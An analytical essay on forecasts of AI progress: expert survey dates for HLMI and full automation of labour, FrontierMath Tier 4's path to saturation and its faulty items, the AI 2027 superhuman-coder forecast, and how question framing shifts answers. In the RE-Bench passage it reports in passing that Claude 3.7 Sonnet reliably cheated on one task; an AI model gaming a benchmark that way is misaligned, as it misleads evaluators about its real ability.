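In the middle column, the experts give even odds that AI will do 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. The forecast dates for half of all tasks and for 90% are 15 years apart, and reaching 99% takes another 25. A newspaper could use the same experts' forecasts to report either 2043 or 2068 as the year when AI will do "nearly everything".

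Part of that delay would appear in any S-shaped forecast. A logistic curve that passes 50% after 10 years and 90% after 25 reaches 99% after about 41. The respondents' median of 50 years is about nine years later, which suggests that they expected the last tasks to be unusually hard to solve. The calculation is rough because it treats medians from separate questions as points on one person's curve.

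The published dates for 99% are also a little too early to represent all respondents, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical analysis. Fifteen people gave such an answer for 99% of tasks, compared with six for 90% of tasks by specialised systems. Counting these answers as very late dates would move the median to at most about the 55th percentile of the numerical answers, which is probably a modest change.

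Even a 99% threshold leaves out 1% of the tasks people are paid to do. The survey counted unique tasks, so a task that occupies millions of people counts the same as one that occupies a dozen. HLMI, which covers every task, comes later still.

Respondents expected a single system to take 7.5 years longer to handle 90% of tasks than a group of specialised systems would collectively. The same distinction appears in the records of a small benchmark that has since gone from almost entirely unsolved to fully solved.

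### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned to test AI. Tier 4 is its hardest part. Most of the people who wrote Tier 4 problems were professors or postdoctoral researchers, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Each spent weeks on a piece of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer software can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 50 problems, of which two were public samples and 48 counted towards scores.

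FrontierMath Tier 4 launched on 11 July 2025, when the best score was about 5%, according to 量子位. Five days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a score of 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of 48 problems. By 12 September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, AI had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

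"Solved" could have meant any of three events:

- *One system solves nearly all the problems.* This happened in the summer of 2026 if "nearly all" means 85%, and with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% if it means 95%.
- *Every problem has fallen to some system.* This happened in September 2026, when Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved before.
- *One system solves all the problems in a single run.* Nobody had reported this when the tier reached saturation. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems then scored.

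If the threshold had been 90%, one problem would have determined whether the milestone was reached. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while 量子位 reports 90.2%. On 41 problems, those scores are 36 and 37 correct answers.

The order of the other two events is partly a matter of logic. Let T(i, s) be the date when system s first solves problem i. The date by which every problem has fallen to some system is found by taking the earliest solver of each problem and then the latest of those dates. The date by which one system has solved everything is found by taking each system's last problem and then the earliest of those. In symbols,

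maxᵢ minₛ T(i, s) ≤ minₛ maxᵢ T(i, s).

The year by which every problem has been solved by at least one system can't be later than the year by which a single system has solved them all, because that system has solved each one. It can be earlier. If one system solves problems 1 and 2 and another solves 2 and 3, all three have been solved, but neither system has solved them all. Requiring a system to solve every problem in a single run is stricter still, since it may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

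Epoch AI kept both counts as the records fell:

| Model that set the record | Correct in one run | Solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | all |

The figures in the right-hand column rise with the number of attempts as well as with ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems and together solved eight. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a GPT-5.4 model, in one of ten extra runs, solved a problem no model had solved before. "No AI has solved this" may therefore mean only that nobody has paid for enough attempts. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts and needs 709 attempts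 for an even chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts solve more problems, but the gains shrink. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and 46% were solved in at least one run, but doubling the runs from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. He then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Across all the models and runs Epoch AI had on file, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. He estimated that even unlimited runs of the models available in October 2025 would solve less than 70%.

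The same study found that models tend to solve the same problems. Of the 165 problems that any model had solved, 140 were solved in at least two of six separate groups of runs. Correlation of this kind narrows the gap between the first instance and the last, and it helps to explain why the values in the two Tier 4 columns are so close.

The count of problems ever solved can also serve as an early indicator, because a problem that one model has solved once is a good candidate for the next model to solve reliably. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved 13 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro took the test. It solved 11 of those and four new ones, so about three quarters of its record score came from problems that other models had already solved.

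Two informal forecasts of when AI would solve the last problems in a benchmark did badly. 量子位 recalls that Epoch AI once warned, on its page of sample problems, that AI might not solve some of them for decades, and that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems in Tier 3 to stay unsolved for several years. Both statements were hedged and neither gave a probability, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. They still show that experts can misjudge when AI will solve the last problem, even when they can read it.

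A developer can also exhaust a benchmark by training on it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Memorised answers would have produced the opposite pattern, so GPT-5.2 Pro probably did not rely on them, but this result can't show whether Astra did.

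AI exhausted a set of problems with checkable answers. A model submits a short program that returns the answer, and a correct answer scores a point whether or not the reasoning would satisfy a referee. Jay Pantone, who wrote several of the problems, noted that earlier models had reached his answers by numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have shortened one problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The last problem to be solved was also Pantone's, and according to 量子位 he considered Astra's solution quite close to his own. If the standard had been a sound argument instead of a correct answer, several problems would have later dates, and the year AI exhausted the set might be later too.

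### Faulty items and false ceilings

One bad question can block exhaustion for ever. If the answer key is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Coding benchmarks use automatic tests in place of a key, and a test that insists on a detail missing from the instructions will reject a working program. When a share e of the items has faults like these, a perfect system scores about

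1 − e,

and scores level off there as if AI had reached the limit of its ability.

When it released FrontierMath, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. At that rate, the chance that all 48 problems in the original Tier 4 are sound is 0.93⁴⁸, or about 3%. A forecaster who accepted this estimate should have given a perfect score almost no chance, however fast AI improved.

The real error rate was much higher. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 count towards scores. If all 19 faulty problems had made a perfect system lose a point, it would have scored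 31 out of the original 50, or 62%. The maximum was probably higher, because some of the errors may have been too small to change the answer.

Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether an unsolved problem is faulty or just hard. The October 2025 study of Tiers 1–3 estimated that current models could not solve 30% of the problems even with repeated attempts. It attributed 10 percentage points of that to faults, described as a cautious allowance, and concluded that 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach. The new version corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers (43%). Faults could therefore account for all of the 30%, although models had probably earned credit on some of the faulty problems too.

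Benchmark errors tend to be found late, because someone has to look closely at an answer that disagrees with the key, and weak models give too many wrong answers for that to be worthwhile. Epoch AI found two faults in Tier 4 while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, one in the grading software and one in the wording of a problem. Correcting them raised the scores of several models that had been out for some time, so on a graph those models appear to have improved after their release.

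The larger review began after OpenAI's own testing found more mistakes than expected, according to 量子位. Epoch AI used two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked each one. Using models as a first filter is efficient but could bias the result, since they are most likely to flag problems where their answers differ from the key. If a removed problem was badly worded but also very hard, removing it brought exhaustion forward. The human check reduces this risk.

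Revising a benchmark can also make a forecasting question ambiguous. Suppose someone had asked in July 2025 when AI would solve "all 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4". Seven of them have since been removed, so the literal answer is "never", but most people would accept September 2026. Organisers can avoid the dispute by stating in advance that the question follows the latest corrected version, who may remove an item, and whether the date is void if more than, say, a fifth of the items are removed.

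### From a saturated benchmark to real work

Even a clean benchmark covers only part of a job. The model that finished Tier 4 could solve only two of the 68 open Erdős problems, so we can learn little about research mathematics from a forecast of saturation until someone estimates the gap between saturating a benchmark and doing the real work. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate this gap for programming in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive.

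Such a system does all the coding involved in AI research, in any human researcher's area, thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company can also afford to run thirty copies for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget. No benchmark tests for this. The method starts with the date T_sat at which AI saturates a related benchmark and adds the time needed to cross the gaps G₁ to G₇ between the benchmark and the job:

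T = T_sat + (G₁ + … + G₇)/v − L.

The gaps are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and v is the average pace relative to 2024, which rises as AI helps with AI research. L is how far ahead, in time, a company's internal models are of its public ones. This is a simplified version of their simulation, which draws thousands of values for each quantity and lets the pace change over time.

The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of tasks such as speeding up the code that trains a model. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a lucky guess could succeed and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. In eight hours, a median human expert scores 0.66 on RE-Bench, and the best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The benchmark has no fixed maximum score, but the estimated ceilings of the tasks average 1.67. The forecasters therefore defined saturation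 as 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, to be sure it was possible.

They then fitted a logistic curve to the record scores. Their upper limit for the curve was a guess centred on 2.0, and changing it by 0.25 moved the saturation date by about half a year. The fitted curve reached saturation in 2026. Lifland's own 80% interval was wider, from September 2025 to January 2031, partly because no model had set a new record in the first quarter of 2025.

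The gaps came next. Each has a milestone that is strictly harder than the one before it, and the forecasters estimated the months between them. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave separate estimates. The medians, in months at the pace of 2024, were:

| What the system must learn to handle after saturation | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
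| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last row adds the medians of the gaps, which understates the typical total. Most of the gaps have lognormal distributions, which stretch much further above the median than below it. Lifland's gap for vague goals has a median of 6 months and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months, which implies a mean of about 21 months. When several such gaps are added, one of them is often very long, so the median of the sum is higher than the sum of the medians.

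This method prevents a saturated benchmark from being mistaken for a fully solved task. It also shows where forecasters disagree. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same forecast for saturation, but their models gave medians of 2028 and 2032 respectively, so the difference arises after saturation. As the table shows, FutureSearch expects far longer waits for feedback, codebases and unknown factors.

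Its weakness is that the sizes of the gaps are mostly guesses, though the data was better for time horizons and falling costs than for the rest. For vague goals, Lifland guessed how much losing automatic feedback would hurt a system, multiplied that by two further guesses, and had the model o3-mini combine the ranges. According to a disclaimer from December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. By then Lifland and Jurkovic had also found a coding error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development before it reached the goal. In one example, the program used a speedup factor of 3.06 instead of 1.87 for AI halfway to the goal. The error had moved the model's median by about nine months.

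A superhuman coder arrives when AI acquires the last of the missing abilities, so its date is a maximum, like an exhaustion year. The forecast adds the gaps one after another, although developers work on several abilities at once and some may be in place before the benchmark is saturated. An ability already in place by then should have a gap of zero, but a lognormal distribution never gives exactly zero. The forecasters allowed for overlap by making some gaps small, such as the 1.4 months for interacting projects, so the total depends on how well they judged the overlap.

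In May 2025 Lifland revised the model after outside criticism, mainly to reflect diminishing returns to research. The median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, and the new 80% interval ran from February 2026 to 2095. The two most likely single years were still 2027 and 2028. They are earlier than the median because the long upper tails of the gaps make the median later without changing the most likely years.

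## Why automating all tasks and automating all jobs get different dates

A superhuman coder would take over one occupation, while the broadest milestones in the ESPAI cover all of them. AI Impacts words one of these milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in terms of tasks and the other, full automation of labor (FAOL), in terms of occupations. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. A newspaper could report either date as the year by which researchers think machines have an even chance of outperforming human workers at everything.

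### One event in two wordings

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| What respondents should ignore | Anything where being human is itself an advantage | The same |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | The same |
| State of the machines | They "can accomplish" the tasks | They "can be built" to do the work |
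| Assumption about science | It continues without major disruption | None stated |
| Questions that come first | Four tasks from a list of 39 | Four occupations |

Suppose that every occupation consists of tasks, and let Tᵢ be the year in which machines can first do task i to the standard. Machines can do an occupation once they can do the last of its tasks, and FAOL arrives with the last occupation. So

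FAOL = max(Tᵢ over tasks that belong to an occupation) ≤ max(Tᵢ over all tasks) = HLMI.

A task that belongs to no occupation can delay HLMI but not FAOL, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI to have arrived by any given year.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, originally meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former employee of the project. That meaning gives the same order, because the full set of tasks then includes every occupation. The FAOL definition also calls an occupation "the task".

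The argument fails only if a job contains something that isn't a task. A machine might write any letter, book any meeting and draft any budget on request, yet be unable to run an office because it can't decide which of these needs doing today. If deciding what needs doing is also a task, HLMI includes it, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents who think of tasks only as work someone assigns could reasonably put FAOL later.

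### The dates in four surveys

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Wait for HLMI | Wait for FAOL | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 45 years | 120 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 years | 142 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 years | 74 years | 4.1 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from the former employee's post. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's account of the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers it had collected in December 2024. For HLMI in the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave a preliminary figure of 37 years, or 2059. Portfolio repeats that date, but AI Impacts' later work uses 2060.

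The gap fell to 56 years in 2024, the smallest so far, but the two forecasts moved further apart in relative terms. Respondents expected to wait 2.7 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI in 2016, and 4.1 times as long in 2024.

The FAOL date has also changed more between surveys. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly changed, and then 48 years earlier in a single year. Part of the reason is extrapolation. Respondents in the fixed-years half of the survey gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, so any later date depends on the curve that analysts fit to their answers. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a respondent who gives 40% within 50 years has a median of 68 years, while one who gives 30% has a median of 97 years, which is 29 years later.

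Extrapolation can't explain the gap itself, because the gap already appears at dates that respondents did consider. In 2023 the aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Those waits of 4 and 14 years have a ratio of 3.5, close to the ratio at 50%. The method of combining answers doesn't cause the gap either. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues list the median replies on FAOL as 50, 100 and 200 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The median of 100 years for a 50% chance is shorter than the aggregate's 120 but still more than twice the wait for HLMI.

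### Testing the explanations

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the two questions, so the two groups should have similar views about AI. Chance could cause small differences, but it is very unlikely to put FAOL more than fifty years later in four surveys running. The cause must be in the questions or in how people read them. According to Portfolio, the 2024 study describes the reason for such a large gap as unclear, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

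The former employee's best guess is that respondents have something small in mind when they read "task". Results for individual jobs support this. Respondents expected machines to take longer to become surgeons or AI researchers than to do any of the 39 listed tasks. One of those tasks, solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, had a later date than HLMI. Together, the forecasts imply that machines will be able to do *every task* before they can do the single job of surgeon. So the gap appears as soon as respondents are asked about a job instead of a task, and doesn't depend on some obscure occupation that machines master last.

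A narrower version of this explanation is that respondents think of tasks as mental work and of jobs as including physical work. The post points out that AI researchers would then have to expect more than fifty years of AI-assisted robotics before a machine matches the human hand. The task list is also evidence against this version, since in 2016 it included physical tasks such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO. But each person saw only a few of the tasks, so many who answered the HLMI question may have seen no physical ones.

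The preceding questions could have a similar effect. Someone who has just considered four tasks may take "every task" to mean everything of that kind, and someone who has just considered surgery may picture harder things. Respondents gave the listed jobs later dates than most of the tasks, so the examples would make the forecast for all jobs later than the forecast for all tasks, as observed. The post suggests comparing the HLMI forecasts of people who happened to get hard tasks with those of people who got easy ones. AI Impacts has published anonymised responses, so outsiders could try this without a new survey. A difference would show that examples affect the forecasts, but not which forecast is better, because thinking about surgery may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task".

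Respondents may also have thought about adoption when they answered the FAOL question, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines do the work. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake when they wrote that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted much of their report, so it is weak evidence about how AI researchers read the question, but it does show that the label is easy to misread this way. If adoption explained the whole gap, respondents would be expecting people to keep jobs for more than half a century after machines could do them better and more cheaply. Driverless taxis show that deployment can lag, but a lag that long would be extraordinary. Adoption is also a poor explanation for the late date for surgeons, because the wording of that question,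 "fully automatable", is harder to mistake for deployment. AI Impacts could measure the effect by asking a third group directly about adoption.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL dates might be later because respondents allowed for a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe would have to be enormous. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points for FAOL in 2023 puts its probability at about 15% in 2047, when HLMI has a probability of 50%. If the two milestones were the same event and a disruption would prevent it, the chance d of a disruption before 2047 would have to satisfy

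0.5 × (1 − d) = 0.15,

which makes d 70%. The true curve probably rises faster at first than a straight line, but even a FAOL probability of 25% would require d to be 50%. The post doubts that nuclear war, extreme climate change or a pandemic much worse than COVID is anywhere near that likely over the period. It also doubts that most respondents noticed the missing sentence.

Many respondents probably didn't think for long about any of these questions. Asking for a year instead of a probability moves the HLMI date by about twenty years, and medians of exactly 50, 100 and 200 years look like round guesses. The commentator thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the 2023 respondents' probabilities for a list of developments by 2043 contradict one another. He also thinks AI would be vastly better than humans on the day HLMI arrived, and objects to the low probability respondents gave to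 this being true two years later. That objection is less convincing, since machines could reach HLMI by being slightly better at everything. But carelessness alone would scatter the answers in both directions. It could produce the same large gap four times only by making respondents more easily swayed by the wording, for instance if they relied on whatever "task" or "labor" first brought to mind.

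A reader's comment on the post suggests that respondents who see AI as a controllable tool may resist the idea of automating all jobs, which would include those of managers and political leaders, by giving a remote date. But "every task" includes the decisions these people make, so this explanation also depends on respondents reading "task" narrowly and overlooking decisions that they notice when asked about jobs.

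The evidence therefore suggests that respondents read "task" narrowly, and the examples probably reinforced that reading. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people both questions and then showing them the argument that FAOL can't come after HLMI. If most of them moved FAOL earlier, the HLMI date would be closer to their considered view, but if they moved HLMI later, the HLMI date that journalists have been quoting would be too early.

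Headline figures have mostly come from the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the preliminary report on the 2022 survey, Grace described the headline as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). A later reanalysis of the 2023 survey pooled the answers to both questions and got 2073. The former employee thinks FAOL may be the better guide for people worried about advanced AI, because an AI that can't do an AI researcher's job falls short of what they mean by AGI. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has a separate question about AI researchers, which addresses that concern more directly than either HLMI or FAOL.

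### Other places to put the finish line

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 introduced the name HLMI but used it for an easier milestone, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Most" could leave out nearly half of all professions, and the machines don't have to be cheap. Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports overall medians of 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

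LEAP's definition of AGI is less demanding than the ESPAI's definition of HLMI because it requires only 90% of the tasks, excludes occupations that are mainly physical and allows up to five times the human cost. It is stricter in other ways because it requires a commercial product and compares that product with strong professionals.

Metaculus defines its AI milestones by sets of tests rather than by whole occupations. A single system must pass every test in a set, so the hardest one determines the date. The set for "weakly general" AI combines a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person, with pronoun puzzles, a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The set for the first general AI system is harder: a two-hour Turing test, assembling a complicated model car, a broad set of exam questions and a programming benchmark. Anyone can check the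 results, but a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs.

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines its "automated coder" milestone as the point when an AI company would rather give up all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Suppose a company's programmers would produce 100 units of software a year without AI, the AI would produce 120 without them, and together they produce 300. The company would give up the programmers rather than the AI, so the AI qualifies, even though losing the programmers would cut the company's output by 60%. The milestone can therefore arrive well before AI makes human programmers unnecessary.

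The superhuman coder that Lifland and Jurkovic forecast would easily pass this test. A consistent forecaster who gives the superhuman coder a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date must therefore give the automated coder at least a 50% chance by then. This means the last row of the table below also shows the latest possible median for the automated coder.

| End point | Who answered, and when | Median |
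|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply (FAOL) | ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP's AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| LEAP's AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047 |
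| Metaculus' "weakly general" AI | About 1,800 forecasters, as of July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus' first general AI system | About 1,900 forecasters, as of July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Superhuman coder | Lifland, May 2025 | March 2030 |

Some experts think AGI is already here if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This definition set no cost limit and didn't require the system to do every task. Of the respondents, 22.3% said such a system exists, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five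 years.

### Definition or forecaster

Measuring how a definition affects the date requires comparing similar forecasters. The ESPAI randomly assigned people to its two sets of questions, so its 56-year gap comes from the questions. The Metaculus comparison is nearly as good, because many of the same people probably answered both questions and the dates are from the same month. Most of the four-year gap there therefore reflects the harder tests.

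Müller and Bostrom's results show the effect of changing the forecasters while keeping the same definition. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among participants in conferences on AGI, 2048 among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association and for a group of the most cited AI researchers. The medians for a 90% chance were further apart, from 2065 to 2093. LEAP's experts and superforecasters also shared a definition, and their medians differed by only three years.

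Most other pairs in the table differ in both the milestone and the group of forecasters. Metaculus' date for the first general AI system is 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Passing a few tests is easier than doing 90% of the tasks in office work, but Metaculus forecasters may also expect faster progress than the LEAP experts do. We can't tell how much each cause contributes to the gap unless one group answers the other's question.

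LEAP's AGI omits physical work and a tenth of the tasks, and its cost limit alone should make it arrive 2.3 years earlier than HLMI if costs halve every year. Yet the LEAP experts' median, 2050, is eight years later than the ESPAI's, and the true difference is larger because the LEAP figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. LEAP also requires a commercial product and the panel's agreement, which could account for a few of those years. The rest probably comes from differences in who answered and in how the two organisations asked the question and combined the answers.

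Respondents who give similar dates can also hold different views. Müller and Bostrom's respondents said 2040, about 28 years away, for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The ESPAI's 2024 respondents said 2042, 18 years away, for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

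## Asking for a year or for a probability

Experts who share a definition can still give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance over the same period.

### Two forms of one question

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives both forms of the questions about single tasks. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the percentage chance that a task will be feasible within the next 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the task has "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance" (50%) and "a high chance" (90%) of being feasible. In both forms, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it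 in less than a year.

For HLMI the longest period is 40 years instead of 50, because of a typo in the 2016 survey that the 2023 survey kept.

Someone with a settled CDF in mind would give points on that same curve whether asked for a year or for a probability.

Each form of the question goes to a random half of the respondents. Respondents also see a random selection of questions, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each person keeps the same framing throughout, to reduce confusion. As with the split between HLMI and FAOL, a large gap between the halves must come from the question. The drawback is that nobody answers both ways, so no respondent has to notice or explain the contradiction.

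### The answers side by side

AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 survey gives the median answers on HLMI before any curve-fitting. In the table below, the figures in brackets are linearly interpolated from the answers on either side.

| Years from 2023 | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
| 10 | (23%) | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | (77%) | 50% |
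| 50 | 90% | – |

Each column makes sense on its own, but the two differ in every row where both have a value. One half of the respondents reaches a 50% chance after 20 years and the other half after 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found the same two-to-one ratio, with 17 years for one half and 34 for the other.

A median year can fairly be compared with a median probability, because anyone whose curve reaches 50% within 20 years must also give at least 50% as the probability for 20 years. The two halves should contain about the same share of such people. At least half of those who named years fit this description, but fewer than half of those who named probabilities do, since their median is 30%.

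For the job of retail salesperson, the 2016 survey has all six medians:

| Years from 2016 | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
| 10 | (34%) | 30% |
| 13.5 | 50% | (41%) |
| 20 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | – | 91.5% |

The two halves nearly agree about the first ten years, but they are 30 percentage points apart at 20 years. The gap remained in 2023. About 85% of the people who named years put even odds on an automated salesperson by 2043 or earlier. If the two formats gave the same answers, about 85% of the people asked for probabilities should have given 2043 at least 50%. But their median was 50% and a quarter of them gave 30% or less, so the actual share was between a half and three quarters.

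### How regularly the effect appears

In 2016, Grace and colleagues found framing effects in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. Respondents asked for years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, while those asked for probabilities gave 30%. A regression that also accounted for region, seniority and citations estimated that asking for years shortened the expected wait by about 29%, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. The regional difference was much larger, with respondents who had studied in North America expecting to wait nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

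*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a bigger effect in 2019, when asking for years instead of probabilities made the forecast wait 57% shorter, enough to turn 40 years into 17. Most of those respondents were asked about a different milestone, machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, so the effect doesn't depend on the ESPAI's "every task" wording. Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 survey also produced later dates when it fixed the years and asked for probabilities. For 2024, Portfolio gives only the combined dates, which don't show whether the effect recurred.

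The strength of the effect varies along the curve. AI Impacts says the fixed-years framing gave later dates for every 2016 question about jobs, but for truck drivers both halves reached even odds at ten years. For the 32 single tasks, the two halves' medians can sometimes be compared directly, because the date one half named was exactly 10, 20 or 50 years ahead, and the other half had given a probability for that date. There are 17 such matches at even odds, and the other half's probability was below 50% in eight of them, exactly 50% in six and above 50% in three. There are 16 matches at 90%, and the other half's probability was below 90% in 14 of them.

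At most about 50 people answered about any one task, counting both forms of the question, so a single match is weak evidence. But the pattern suggests that for narrow tasks, the two forms produce different answers mostly about when success becomes nearly certain.

The widest gap was for the Go milestone with limited practice. People who named years gave it a 90% chance within 19.5 years, while those who named probabilities gave it a 25% chance within 20. The published wait of 17.6 years combines both groups' answers.

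### Possible causes

Respondents who name probabilities might take the years on the form as a hint about the plausible range and spread their probabilities across it. A list from 10 to 50 years would then make forecasts later for near milestones and earlier for remote ones. Folding laundry fits the first prediction. In 2016, respondents who named years gave it a 90% chance within ten years, while those who named probabilities gave it 55%. The job of AI researcher contradicts the second prediction. Respondents who named years gave that job a 50% chance of automation within 50 years, while those who named probabilities gave only 10%, although the hint should have raised their answer. Organisers could test for this effect by offering one group 5, 10 and 20 years and another 20, 50 and 100, then comparing the two groups' probabilities for 20 years.

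A dislike of extreme probabilities would make people's answers too high for near years and too low for distant ones. The 14 matches at 90% fit the prediction for distant years. But for HLMI, the answers of people who named probabilities were also lower than those of people who named years at the ten-year mark, where this dislike should have made them higher. Many respondents also used the ends of the scale. In 2023 the median probability of full automation of labor within ten years was 0%, and more than a quarter of respondents gave 100% for an automated salesperson by 2073.

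Perhaps the bias is in the answers of people asked for a year, who hesitate to write down a distant one. That would matter most for remote milestones, yet the gap between the two groups also appears within a decade. For six of the 2016 tasks, people who named years were 90% sure of success within ten years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance of success in that time between 40% and 70%. A form with a menu of date ranges running to the year 2500 would make late answers easier to give, and if hesitation matters, the gap should narrow.

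A preference for round numbers probably plays some part. The median answers for HLMI are all round: 5, 20 and 50 years among respondents asked for years, and 10%, 30% and 50% among those asked for probabilities. But rounding alone would move some dates earlier and others later, so it can't explain a gap that nearly always has the same direction. The words next to the numbers might explain it. Respondents may read "a high chance" as closer to 75% than 90%, and those who go by the words will name an earlier year. This would explain why the gap for single tasks is clearest at 90%, but not why the gap for HLMI is so large at 50%. Deleting the words from half the forms would be a simple test.

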